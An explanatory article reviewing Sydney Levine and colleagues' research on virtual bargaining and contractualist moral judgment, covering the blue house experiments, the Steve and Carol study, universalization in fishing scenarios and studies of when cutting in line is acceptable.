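# Sydney Levine's research on when rules may be broken and virtual bargaining

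## What virtual bargaining is and what it predicts

Sydney Levine is a cognitive scientist who studies how people judge right and wrong, especially how they decide when breaking a rule is acceptable. She is an assistant professor of psychology at New York University and a part-time visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. With Max Kleiman-Weiner, Nick Chater, Fiery Cushman and Joshua Tenenbaum, she has proposed that people sometimes decide by "virtual bargaining". They imagine everyone affected negotiating over whether to allow the breach, and they judge it acceptable if they think everyone would agree to it.

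*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) starts with a company that requires its employees to send their supervisor a progress report by 5pm on Friday. An employee can probably send the report late if they spent all of Friday helping the supervisor contain a disaster, if their spouse goes into labour that afternoon, or if they have briefed the supervisor several times a day and have nothing to add. Lateness looks much worse if the supervisor has been complaining about the employee's output, or if the supervisor is away and the report goes to the boss one level up. The rule is the same in every case, but the cases differ in whether the supervisor would agree to a request for more time. When that is hard to guess, people are unsure whether lateness is acceptable.

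The proposal also covers unwritten rules, such as the rule against lying. According to the proposal, people can simulate such a discussion in their heads, and their society (in the experiments, the participants' society) accepts the result as a basis for a moral decision.

### Why a useful rule must sometimes fail

Rules help people act consistently, coordinate with one another and spot free-riders. They also reduce how much people have to think, and Levine and her co-authors build on this benefit. Working out the best thing to do can take a lot of time and information, so for routine matters it is better to follow a rule that gives a fairly good answer most of the time.

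A rule saves thought only if it has the right level of detail. Suppose an office tells its staff to pay for fast delivery of printer paper whenever a client wants print-outs by Tuesday. That rule doesn't help when the office runs out of toner or the deadline is Wednesday. "Maximize profits" applies to every purchase but rarely tells staff what to buy. Workable rules fall between these extremes, and at that level they will forbid some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones. Adding exceptions reduces these errors but gives people more to write down, remember and apply. Any useful rule will therefore fail in some cases, and new circumstances will cause other failures that nobody foresaw.

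Levine and colleagues argue that this can make breaking a rule rational. If a rule is a low-effort approximation of the ideal answer, a person may set it aside when the approximation is clearly and unacceptably far off. This doesn't settle what the ideal answer is, and moral theories disagree about it.

### Rules, outcomes and agreements

Psychologists have mostly borrowed from two families of moral philosophy, deontology and consequentialism. Deontology is the view that duties, rights and prohibitions limit what a person may do. According to its psychological counterpart, the rule-based account, people judge an act by whether it breaks a rule. Consequentialism is the view that only the consequences of an act matter. According to its counterpart, the outcome-based account, people judge an act by the total good and harm it produces.

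Contractualism, the third family, makes an act permissible if those affected would, under suitable conditions, agree to it. Some philosophers reserve the word for one branch of the family and call the branch that descends from Thomas Hobbes contractarianism; Levine and her co-authors use "contractualism" for both. Its best-known modern versions differ over who is bargaining and why:

- John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in society they would occupy.
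- T. M. Scanlon, whose theory is the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry, holds that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it.
- David Gauthier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry explains, derived morality from a bargain among self-interested people who know their own talents and holdings and who each watch how much they concede relative to the others.

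An outcome-based account adds up good and harm, so a large gain for one person can cancel a loss for another. In virtual bargaining, someone whose agreement is necessary can refuse to take that loss.

Levine uses these philosophers' theories of how people ought to act to describe how people actually judge. Le Pargneux (2025) defends this borrowing in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, arguing that philosophers build their theories partly by checking them against ordinary intuitions, so a theory with a long following probably captures something about those intuitions. The approach also gives Levine and her co-authors something they can measure, because it replaces the question of whether breaking a rule is acceptable with the factual question of whether the people affected would agree to breaking it.

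### Bargaining without talking

The idea of an unspoken bargain came from research on games. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, began with an old puzzle in which I cannot decide what to do until I know what you will do, and you are in the same position. Game theory's standard answer is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. But many games have several equilibria, and the concept gives no way to choose among them.

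Levine and her co-authors illustrate this with a game for two players, each of whom chooses A or B without consulting the other. If both play A, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 9. If both play B, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 11. If their choices differ, both get 0. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria. But if the two could talk, player 1 would never agree to B, and player 2 knows it. Both therefore play A without communicating. Le Pargneux points out that they do not have to rehearse a conversation consciously either. They may simply see what the bargain would be and act on it.

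Choosing A in this game isn't evidence that people bargain in their heads, because two players who cared only about the total would also choose it, 19 against 12. Misyak and Chater offer another game, in which one equilibrium pays 10 and 1 and the other pays 5 and 5. The unequal outcome has the larger total, 11 against 10, but the player who would get 1 would not accept it, so virtual bargainers settle on 5 and 5. Misyak and Chater provisionally measure how good a bargain is by multiplying the players' gains over what each would have without an agreement, a rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining. If each player would have nothing without an agreement, the unequal outcome scores 10 and the equal one scores 25.

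They add that players who could share out their winnings afterwards, and trusted each other to do it, would always choose the option with the largest total and then divide it. Bargaining and maximising the sum would then lead to the same choice and differ only in how the winnings are divided.

Virtual bargaining can also lead to outcomes that are not equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by cheating, so both cheat. Misyak and Chater added a third move, the boobytrap, which works like cooperation except that its user gets 1 point less and a player who cheats against it loses 100. Each player gets 20 points if both cheat and 29 if both use the boobytrap. Under standard reasoning, neither player would use the trap, because cooperating always gives 1 point more. Players who could talk would see the trap's value, because it makes a promise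 to cooperate safe, and each would need to use it only slightly more than one time in fourteen to remove the gain from cheating. Among eighteen students at the University of Warwick, cheating fell from 92.5% of choices in the ordinary dilemma to 8.9% in the full game with the trap, though Misyak and Chater acknowledge that a model of players who choose with some random error could also explain the drop.

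One objection to turning this theory of coordination into a theory of moral judgment is that bargains reflect power. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* gives the example of a gangster and his frightened side-kick. If the side-kick hands over a stolen watch, the gangster keeps it, even if the side-kick is poorer and would benefit more from it. Both men can foresee that outcome, but few people would call it fair. Rawls called the principle behind such agreements "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier's answer was to require that the bargainers start from positions they had not reached by making anyone else worse off. Levine's theory has no explicit condition of this kind, and the case she and her co-authors chose does not test how the theory handles unequal power, because it involves two neighbours with no hold over each other.

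The other objection is that an imagined agreement binds nobody. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote of the hypothetical contract that "it is no contract at all", and *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* applies his remark to virtual bargaining, asking why either player should feel a reason to keep to the result of bargaining that never took place. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to justify breaking a rule. It is much weaker against a claim about psychology, since people may well treat an imagined agreement as permission whether or not they should.

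### The blue house

*The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, a 2018 conference paper by Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, tests the claim with a case in which a familiar rule gives a doubtful answer and the terms of a deal are easy to work out. A mysterious and very wealthy stranger offers a man named Hank $1 million in cash to paint his next-door neighbour's house blue. The neighbour is on vacation and can't be reached for a week, and the stranger wants an answer today. Hank can take the money and paint the house without permission, or he can turn the stranger away.

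The rule is that only the owner may decide what happens to a house. But the rule wasn't designed for a stranger offering a fortune, and a neighbour who came home to a blue house and a large share of the money might be delighted. The case is deliberately strange so that participants have no ready-made verdict and the researchers can vary both the sum and the damage, from painting the mailbox to demolishing the house. This also makes it somewhat removed from ordinary life. A supervisor who accepts one late report has to think about later deadlines, while a decision about Hank sets hardly any precedent.

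If people judge Hank by an imagined bargain, they must estimate what the neighbour would want. The researchers measured this as the compensation demanded, the smallest sum people say they would need in order to accept a given damage to their own property. Answers vary widely. Most people care little about the colour of their mailbox, but somebody's grandfather may have carved it. Hank cannot know which sort of neighbour he has, so the model assumes a cautious estimate, the 90th percentile, a figure that would satisfy nine people in ten. The 2018 formula for the probability p that a person calls Hank's acceptance of the offer morally acceptable is:

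p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(offer − β × compensation)))

Here exp is the exponential function. The parameter β scales up the compensation to cover the neighbour's trouble, hurt feelings and any harm to the relationship, and γ sets how sharply judgments respond to the difference between the offer and this scaled-up compensation. When the two are equal, p is one half. It moves towards 1 as the offer increases and towards 0 as the compensation increases.

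Both terms are in units of utility, meaning how much the money is worth to a person, because an extra $1,000 is worth less on top of $1,000,000 than on top of $100. Levine and colleagues converted dollars to utility by raising them to the power 0.25, an exponent they fitted to their data. For example, a neighbour's demand of $10,000 becomes 10 units, an offer of $1,000,000 becomes 31.6, and an offer of $100 becomes 3.2. With illustrative values of β = 1 and γ = 0.1, p is about 0.90 for the larger offer and 0.34 for the smaller one.

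Because of the conversion, β strongly affects how much the stranger must offer. At β = 2, the same neighbour's demand counts as 20 units, and the stranger would have to offer $160,000 for the chance of approval to reach one half. In another version, the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son instead of offering money. The researchers set the value of the son's life at the equivalent of $20 million, or about 67 units, a figure they say is arbitrary.

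### What the rival accounts predict

The formula compares a benefit with a cost, as other theories also do, and contains no reference to an agreement. Levine and colleagues compared virtual bargaining with five rival theories and worked out what each implies for two judgments: whether Hank may accept, and how much of the stranger's money he should give to the neighbour (the side-payment).

| Account | Effect of a larger offer on acceptability | Effect of greater damage on acceptability | Side-payment |
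|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule-based | None | None | No prediction |
| Lenient rule-based | None | Lowers it | No prediction |
| Simple outcome-based | Raises it | Lowers it | Any amount, or nothing |
| Outcome-based with diminishing returns | Raises it | Lowers it | Half the money, almost whatever the damage |
| Preference-based | Raises it | Lowers it | An amount that tracks the damage, up to the whole offer |
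| Virtual bargaining | Raises it | Lowers it | The cost of the damage, half the money, or the whole offer if the damage exceeds it |

Unlike the other accounts, both rule-based accounts predict that the amount of money offered won't affect how acceptable people find the act, so an effect of the offer would count against both. On the strict version, a basic moral rule holds whatever the material benefit, and the amount of damage shouldn't matter either. On the lenient version, damage does matter, because smashing every window is a worse violation than painting a door.

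Judgments of acceptability cannot distinguish the other three accounts. On an outcome-based account, Hank may accept when the offer, M, is greater than the cost of the damage to his neighbour, c, because the total has then gone up, whoever ends up with the money. On a preference-based account, an act is acceptable if it satisfies the actor's preferences, which include some concern for others. If Hank gives each dollar his neighbour loses some fraction w of the weight he gives his own, he may accept when M is greater than w times c. Two bargainers can find a deal whenever M is greater than c, because Hank can hand over c and still have something left. This fits Misyak and Chater's condition that bargainers also want the largest total once money can change hands afterwards. All three accounts therefore make accepting easier to justify as the offer grows and harder as the damage grows.

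So the test has to come from how the money is divided. A simple outcome-based account does not favour any division, since moving money from Hank to his neighbour leaves the total unchanged. If money has diminishing returns, a dollar does more good for whoever has less, so an even split does the most good when neighbours are about equally rich. The damage hardly affects this split, because the cost of repainting a mailbox is trivial compared with anyone's total wealth. Demolition is the exception, since Hank should first pay for the house and then split what remains. By the same logic, Hank ought to give his neighbour half of any windfall, even one that had nothing to do with the neighbour's property, but people do not ordinarily feel bound to do that.

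On the preference-based account, the payment depends on the damage. Hank compensates his neighbour to the extent that he cares about the loss. If the loss is larger than the offer, he hands over the whole offer, since he has no particular reason to stop at half.

Virtual bargaining can produce all of these payments, depending on how strong a bargaining position people imagine the neighbour has. If he would be content to have his property restored, he gets the cost of the damage and Hank keeps the rest. If he realises that the deal cannot go ahead without him, he can hold out for much more. Nash's measure is the product of the two men's gains. If the stranger offers $1 million, the neighbour would accept $10,000 for the damage alone, and gains are counted in plain dollars, that product is greatest when the neighbour receives $505,000, which leaves each man $495,000 better off. If the damage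 costs more than the stranger is offering, the neighbour should get the whole offer, and even then he would probably have refused. Across many participants, the answers should therefore cluster around the cost of the damage, half the offer, and the whole offer.

That range makes the account easier to satisfy than a theory that predicts a single answer, and the account does not predict how many people should choose each amount. Levine and her co-authors concede that answers would bunch at the same three points if people combined two rival kinds of reasoning, preference-based thinking and an outcome-based concern for diminishing returns. Ruling out that combination requires a story in which Hank could spend the money on someone other than the person whose house he paints.

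## The blue house experiments

### What makes people approve

For the main experiment of their 2024 article, Levine and colleagues recruited 360 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of six versions of a story in which someone either offered Hank $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, or threatened to kill his son. Sixty people read each version. They then said, yes or no, whether it would be morally acceptable for Hank to do each of ten kinds of damage to his neighbour's property, including cutting down a tree, pouring bleach on the lawn and painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter.

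A separate group of 100 people supplied the figures for compensation demanded. They were asked how much Hank would accept for damage to his property, so their answers are guesses about another person's price.

Approval rose with the offer and fell with the damage. The researchers averaged the answers for each pairing of a cash offer with a kind of damage, then fitted a linear regression to predict the log odds of approval (the logarithm of the ratio of approvals to refusals) from the logarithms of the offer and of the compensation demanded. The coefficients were 0.136 for the offer and −0.212 for the compensation, both statistically significant (p < .0001). Assuming natural logarithms, the odds of approval were about 3.5 times as high for an offer of $1 million as for an offer of $100. Neither rule-based account predicts any effect of the offer, so neither can explain the overall pattern.

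The averages hide a deep split, however. A majority of participants, 59.7%, called every case they saw impermissible, just as the strict rule-based account predicts. Levine and colleagues reran the regression on the remaining 123 people and again found both effects, with coefficients of −0.359 for compensation and 0.0727 for the offer. (The two figures don't quite match, since 59.7% of 360 would leave 145 people. They nearly match if one leaves out the 60 who read about the threat, as the regression does.)

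Among these 123 people, the damage had a larger effect than in the full sample, and the offer had only about half as large an effect. Part of that drop may come from how the group was selected. Each person saw only one offer, so if a larger offer makes people less likely to refuse everything, removing those who did also removes some of the offer's effect. Still, the offer's effect is what distinguishes virtual bargaining from the lenient rule-based account, and the evidence for it in this group is fairly weak (p < .05).

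The 2018 conference paper by Levine and colleagues probably reports the same experiment as the 2024 article, since it has the same offers, the same ten damages and the same two groups of 360 and 100 people. The 2024 article doesn't cite the earlier paper or mention shared data, but *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), a paper on language models, credits the study with 360 participants to the 2018 paper. Without evidence that the data were collected twice, the two reports should count as one result, not as a finding and its replication.

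The 2018 analysis used the formula with β and γ and reported a close fit, R = 0.935, where 1 would be perfect. This fit is weak evidence of whether people bargain in their heads, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same data they used to measure the fit, and because the outcome-based and preference-based accounts predict the same pattern.

### How much Hank owes

The division of the money is a better test. The researchers asked everyone, including people who disapproved, to suppose that Hank had accepted the offer and to say how much he should give his neighbour. Answers clustered at half the offer for every kind of damage and every cash offer. They also clustered at the whole offer, mostly when it was too small to cover the damage, such as $100 for demolishing the house.

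A peak at the cost of the damage is harder to see because that cost varies with the kind of damage. Levine and colleagues set aside answers equal to the whole offer or close to half of it, and took the geometric mean of the rest, which is less distorted by a few huge sums than an ordinary mean is. For offers of $10,000 and more, this figure rose with the compensation demanded. For offers of $100 and $1,000, which seldom cover the loss, the two were virtually unrelated. Virtual bargaining predicts both results, but this analysis assumes that the remaining answers form a peak and measures only its location.

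Payment for the damage is also the least distinctive prediction. Hank has already done the damage when participants name a sum, so an ordinary rule that people pay for what they break would lead to the same answer. The even split is more informative, and an experiment in the 2018 paper helps explain it.

Levine and colleagues gave 151 people one of three stories involving $1 million and asked which choice would be most morally acceptable for Hank. He could share the money with the neighbour, give it to charity, refuse it or keep it all. When the stranger wanted the neighbour's house painted, participants most often chose sharing. When the stranger wanted Hank's own house painted, they most often chose keeping it all. In the third story, the neighbour's house ended up blue because of a misunderstanding that did not involve Hank, and a stranger happened to give Hank $1 million with no strings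 attached.

In this last story, participants chose sharing about as often as when Hank painted the house himself. The researchers had expected them not to treat the neighbour as an affected party, since Hank had done nothing to him. But after the accident, the vast majority gave a small sum, enough to have the house repainted, and hardly anyone divided the money equally. When Hank did the painting, many people chose an even split and many others chose $5,000, which may reflect the cost of repainting.

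This comparison counts against the outcome-based account with diminishing returns, under which an even split is best in both stories. Virtual bargaining explains the difference more easily, because Hank needs the neighbour's agreement only when the money depends on painting the neighbour's house.

### Steve and Carol

The 2024 article tests the combination of rival accounts more directly by adding other people Hank could spend the money on. Hank reads in the newspaper that a woman mistakenly gave a painting company the address of her neighbour, Carol, who came home to a pink house. Later that day, a stranger offers him $1 million to choose a random house from the phone book and paint it blue. The house Hank picks belongs to Steve, whom he has never met and has no time to contact.

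If people judge by what does the most good, they should say Hank ought to take the money and give it to charity, assuming a charity would do more good with it than a typical homeowner. If they think Hank should act on his own concern for others, they should see no reason for him to favour Steve over Carol, since both are strangers who fared equally badly. But if they imagine a bargain, only Steve's agreement matters.

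Levine and colleagues analysed the answers of 163 people, after excluding 46 who had misunderstood the story. Of these, 42.3% said that Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and 41.7% said that he should refuse. Another 3.7% would let him keep everything, and 1.8% (three people) would send the money to charity. Nobody chose to pay only Carol. In total, 86 people would give Steve something, including 17 who would also pay Carol. Participants also thought Hank should give Steve more money than Carol.

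In the article's appendix, the option of paying only Steve appears twice and the option of paying only Carol is missing. This is probably a misprint, because the main text lists both options. If participants saw the list in the appendix, the zero for Carol would mean nothing. But they could still have chosen to pay both people, and far more of them paid only Steve.

These results rule out the simple combination of rival theories, but they are weaker evidence against richer versions. A rule-based theory that includes a duty to compensate for any harm one causes would also favour Steve, since Hank painted Steve's house and had nothing to do with Carol's. It would need a further rule to explain why so many people give the neighbour half of $1 million when repainting costs a few thousand dollars.

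In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Levine and colleagues concede that rule-based and outcome-based theories can both be modified to fit their cases, and say they tested only "core" versions. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues more broadly that Levine and her co-authors overstate, in later work, how many moral judgments the rival theories cannot easily explain.

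The recalibrational theory of anger, a preference-based theory proposed by Aaron Sell and colleagues, also fits the choice between Steve and Carol. It holds that anger evolved as a way to bargain for better treatment. People become angry when someone has given their welfare too little weight, and showing anger pushes the offender to give it more. On this theory, Hank pays Steve to prevent or soften his anger. Carol has no reason to be angry with Hank, so he owes her nothing. Combined with a separate concern for even splits, the theory also explains how people divided the money in the main experiment.

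Levine and colleagues acknowledge all of this and partly incorporate the theory into their own. They suggest that two people who expect to deal with each other repeatedly might use virtual bargaining to settle how much weight each gives the other's welfare, and that anger might be one way of enforcing the result. They also propose experiments that vary how close the neighbours are and how likely they are to meet again. These could separate the two accounts, because future treatment matters much more between people who will meet again, while a one-off bargain over a house does not depend on future treatment. Until someone runs them, the Steve and Carol result supports both theories.

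### The unreasonable neighbour

In the experiments so far, participants knew almost nothing about the owner whose agreement Hank needed. They may have imagined a generic sensible owner, or tried to work out what this particular owner would accept. Moral philosophers disagree about which approach is right. Scanlon would discount a stubborn owner's unreasonable refusal, whereas in Gauthier's theory people bargain from their own preferences.

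Levine and colleagues tested this with the original $1 million offer to paint the house. In half the stories, the neighbour was very reasonable and likely to agree, especially if he thought the deal would leave him better off. In the other half, he was very unreasonable, "incredibly protective of his house" and likely to refuse even if he thought he would gain. Participants chose among the four options from 2018. The researchers, following a plan they had registered in advance, compared how often people chose to accept and share.

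With 145 participants, sharing was more popular when the neighbour was reasonable, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055). The researchers repeated the study with 582 people and found a clear difference (p < .0001). On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was about 0.16 in the smaller study and 0.32 in the larger one. Participants give weight even to a refusal described in the story as unreasonable, so they don't seem to replace the real neighbour with an idealised one.

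An outcome-based account could predict some of this shift. A man who is fiercely protective of his house suffers more when he finds it blue, so painting it does less good overall. But the deal would be a net loss only if his distress outweighed everything that $1 million could do for Hank and for him. In the story, he would also refuse even a deal that he thought would benefit him. Someone who took that literally and cared only about total welfare should still tell Hank to accept, and should prefer giving the money to charity whichever neighbour Hank has.

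Participants may have read "better off" less literally, as a matter of money that leaves out the distress. The description changes both the neighbour's attachment to his house and his willingness to make a deal, so it cannot show which one affected people's judgments. A cleaner study would describe two neighbours who care equally about their houses, only one of whom is ever willing to make a deal. Even that would not exclude the possibility that participants were following a rule against doing things to people's property that the owners would refuse to allow.

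### Do people imagine the conversation?

People's choices in these experiments are only indirect evidence of their mental process. For more direct evidence, the 2018 paper reports online interviews in which 24 people wrote answers to a series of open-ended questions about the blue house. When asked only what Hank should do and why, 74% said that he should accept, and 61% brought up paying the neighbour without being prompted. No one mentioned charity at any point, and 43% mentioned property rights.

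When later asked to imagine Hank phoning his neighbour, 76% of participants thought the two would agree. If they were the neighbour, 96% said they would accept an even split. These answers show what people conclude when asked to imagine a negotiation. The unprompted mentions of payment are better evidence that people imagine one on their own, but people can think of paying a neighbour without simulating a conversation with him.

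An imagined bargain can also go wrong. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, point to research showing that people in real negotiations overestimate the strength of their arguments, the fairness of their positions and how far others will agree with them. Some of this misunderstanding persists after the parties have talked. If egocentrism distorts negotiations between people who can correct each other, it should distort a negotiation that one person only imagines at least as much.

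The blue house experiments avoid this problem because participants judge Hank's decision but gain nothing from it. If Hank were real, the $1 million would give him a strong motive to conclude that his neighbour likes blue. The experiments therefore support virtual bargaining mainly as an account of how people judge others, and provide less evidence about how people decide when they stand to profit.

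Levine and colleagues had accepted in 2024 that people may bend an imagined bargain to suit themselves, and gave the example of someone who decides that his neighbour wants bleach on his lawn because he never liked it anyway. They added that people can also misjudge in good faith what others would accept, and argued that the theory helps to diagnose such mistakes. Mullen and Bauman also want an account of how false beliefs about other people systematically distort the bargain. Levine and her co-authors responded to their commentary and 26 others in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), using them to revise the theory and clarify its limits.

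### Why so many people refuse

The participants who rejected every offer are the biggest difficulty for virtual bargaining, since the researchers designed the case to encourage that kind of reasoning. Levine and colleagues consider three explanations. These people may simply follow the rule about property. They may think about agreement but also give great weight to keeping rules, because society benefits when everyone follows them. Or they may imagine an outraged neighbour whom no payment would satisfy.

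Strict rule-following is the simplest explanation, but it cannot fully explain why, in the 2018 paper, more than 90% of people approved when Hank's son was threatened. The researchers assigned people to offers at random, so the group given the threat should have included about as many people who would refuse money on Hank's behalf as the other groups did. Most of those people must therefore have been willing to break the rule to save a life. A rule-based theory can allow for this by adding an exception for emergencies.

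The idea that people give rules extra weight fits both the refusals and the response to the threat. But if that weight can differ from person to person, it can fit almost any number of refusals, so it explains little until someone measures it separately. The experiment with the unreasonable neighbour gives some support to the idea of a hostile neighbour, because expecting a refusal made people less willing to accept and share.

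Levine and colleagues describe a way to test whether people disapprove because they imagine a hostile neighbour. The experimenters would tell participants that the neighbour would happily accept the damage for suitable compensation, but is out of town and cannot consent. People who had imagined an angry neighbour should now approve. People who follow the rule strictly should still refuse, because Hank has no permission. People who give rules extra weight might also refuse, so distinguishing them from strict rule-followers requires another step, such as raising the stakes until keeping the rule means giving up a great deal.

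The story about the reasonable neighbour comes close to this test. But the researchers compared him only with an unreasonable neighbour, not with one participants knew nothing about, so the study cannot show how many habitual refusers would change their minds if given the reassurance.

The wording of the question may also explain some refusals. In the main experiment, people judged whether Hank could carry out the request before anyone mentioned paying the neighbour. In the Steve and Carol story, which included payment as an option, 41.7% refused, though that story involved different people and only one kind of damage. In the interviews, 74% said Hank should accept, but only 43% saw an ethical way for him to do it. One participant wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars". Some people may call an act immoral and mean only that it breaks a rule, even when they think everyone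 concerned would want it done.

The share of people who refuse may also depend on where they live. Levine and colleagues suggest that in societies with little trust, discouraging cheating may matter more than allowing sensible exceptions. All the participants came from Mechanical Turk. In the largest study of the neighbour's character, 80% of participants were white and 99% considered English a primary language.

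The other obvious limit is that the scenario, which involves a stranger with $1 million and a tin of blue paint, is unrealistic. This is deliberate, but it leaves open whether people bargain in their heads when the choice is real. Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun ran five experiments with 3,636 people, including a game with real payoffs, for *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* (2022). They concluded that concerns such as consent and mutual interest heavily shape what people decide. The journal version, *Contractualist tendencies and reasoning in moral judgment and decision making* (2024), covers 4,103 people and is more cautious. It reports typically contractualist choices among many participants and evidence consistent with reasoning about agreements among some.

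## Cutting in line: rule-breaking that affects many people

Hank has to imagine bargaining with only one neighbour, but someone who wants to cut in line would have to imagine bargaining with everyone in it, some of whom will be in more of a hurry than others. Few people could do this while standing at a deli counter. For virtual bargaining to explain judgments about rules that protect many people, there must be an easier way to estimate what a group would accept.

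One candidate is universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) treat it as a rough test of whether others would agree to the act. Someone who breaks a rule but couldn't let everyone else do the same is claiming a special privilege, and the others would presumably object.

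### What if everyone felt free to do it?

The words "felt free" matter because someone who universalizes has to estimate how many people would do the act if they saw nothing wrong with it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but that doesn't make dentistry wrong, because people already feel free to become dentists and most of them don't want to.

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested this with acts that are harmless if a few people do them but harm everybody if many do. In their main story, twenty vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he has learned from the other nineteen that none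 of them will. In one version, the others have enough fish and aren't interested. In the other version, they would all like to use the hook but have decided against it because they worry about the fish.

In both versions, John's act has the same effect, since he catches more and nobody loses. An outcome-based account compares a lake where nobody uses the hook with a lake where one person does, so it predicts the same judgment for both. Someone who universalizes imagines everyone who wants the hook using it, which means only John in the first version and all twenty vacationers in the second. Among the about 600 participants who passed the control questions, 76% found John's act acceptable when nobody else was interested, and 44% did when everyone was.

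Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of an unwritten rule. To check, the researchers gave 250 people a story in which the other vacationers always refuse the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing. Approval of using the hook was 93% when no number of hooks could harm the fish, and 51% when more than five would wipe them out. The vacationers in the story didn't know about this danger, so it couldn't be why they refused the hook.

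In another experiment, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. If the fishermen used it too, the fish would die, but his own business would not suffer. Approval still fell from 71% to about 42% when the fishermen were interested in the oil. People therefore took the fishermen's losses into account, rather than asking only whether John's plan would defeat itself if everyone copied it, as some followers of Immanuel Kant suggest. They would do this if they imagined an agreement that included the fishermen, but also if they cared about total welfare.

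Many participants don't seem to universalize at all. Levine and colleagues had 350 people judge the fishing story six times, with a different number of interested vacationers each time. 55% judged John's act acceptable every time, and 18% judged it unacceptable every time. The other 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell fastest around the point where enough people were interested to harm the fish. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar but weaker pattern in stories such as one about taking a rock from a path. About four in five of those who heard two stories gave the same answer to both.

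The researchers say their experiments can't show whether universalization involves an imagined bargain. People may be asking which rule everyone would agree to, or which rule would do the most good.

### Deli, bathroom and airport queues

There was no rule against John's hook, whereas almost everyone knows the rule against cutting in line. Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the data of 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined waiting at a deli, outside a single bathroom or at airport security, and said whether various people could go ahead without waiting. There were 25 scenarios in all, including these:

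| Person who wants to cut | Wants what the queue is for? | Share who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
| Person who is about to vomit (bathroom) | Yes | 86% |
| Customer who dropped his soup spoon | No | 85% |
| Traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | Yes | 59% |
| Customer who wants more tap water | No | 56% |
| Customer with questions about next week's catering order | No | 31% |
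| Customer who wants another soda | Yes | 31% |
| Customer who wants a sandwich | Yes | 21% |
| Traveller whose flight leaves in 3 hours | Yes | 19% |

(These percentages assume that the figures in the article's appendix count refusals, which is the only reading that fits the article's chart.)

A simple rule would not produce this pattern. "No cutting" would forbid everyone in the table from cutting. "No cutting if you want what the queue is for" would forbid the diabetic customer from cutting and allow the catering customer to, but most participants judged the opposite.

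Participants also rated how each instance of cutting would affect the people in line and the person cutting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut. Their answers to the last question, about universalization, correlated most strongly with their moral judgments. Their ratings of the benefit to the person cutting had no clear effect, but this analysis compared people who judged the same scenario, so it doesn't mean that need is irrelevant. Across scenarios, participants were far more willing to let someone through for urgently needed sugar than for a sandwich.

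The correlation is limited evidence that people universalize before they judge, because the same people gave both the moral judgments and the ratings. Someone who already disapproves of cutting may exaggerate its consequences. Half the participants gave their judgments first and half their ratings, and the order made no significant difference in any scenario. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the consequences when they judged. But the results could look the same if people judged immediately and then chose ratings to match.

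To predict each person's answers, the researchers built a model called a SEP-net, short for "scenarios, evaluation and preferences network". Its simpler version sorts each of a person's ratings into one of four bands, then looks up what most people in that band said about the same scenario. Each rating except the one for how much the person cutting benefits counts as one vote, and the majority of the six votes decides. Ties go to the most common verdict for that location. This model predicted 78.7% of answers correctly, the same as XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. Universalization supplies only one of the six votes, so the model's accuracy is little evidence of how much universalization contributes.

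### When everyone heads for the water

In the fishing experiments, participants read what would happen if many people used the hook. In a real queue, they would have to work out the consequences themselves. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used a simple video game to test whether people do this. Eight characters line up to fetch water, and rocks, trees and other characters can block their way. In each of 39 maps, one character leaves the line and goes straight for the water. Forty-nine people rated how morally acceptable this was, and another 50 rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to leave the line.

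The researchers also simulated what would happen if everyone left the line. Each character took the shortest route to the water and replanned at every step, treating the others as obstacles. This worked well on an open map with plenty of water, but on a map with a narrow entrance, the characters got in each other's way. The simulated results correlated strongly with the second group's ratings (r = 0.84), so people seem able to predict roughly what would happen.

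To explain the moral judgments, Kwon and colleagues combined the simulated results with four measures of what the one character's departure actually did: its effect on total waiting time, the places other characters lost, the time they lost, and the gap between the first and last to finish. The combined model's predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.891. The correlation fell to 0.839 without universalization and to 0.830 without the measure of lost places. People's judgments therefore seem to reflect both what the character's departure did and what would happen if everyone left.

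In one map, the actual outcome isn't enough to explain participants' judgments. A narrow path leads to a single well, and the characters normally enter two at a time. When one of them sneaks in early, total waiting time falls and the others lose very little, yet participants judge the act wrong. If all the characters sneaked in early, it would go badly for everyone.

The estimated effect of each measure is harder to trust than the model's overall fit, because the model uses five overlapping measures to explain only 39 averages. For example, a wider gap between the first and last to finish predicts more approval in the model, which is odd if people dislike inequality. The time others lost has no significant effect in the full model, although every measure does according to the article's text.

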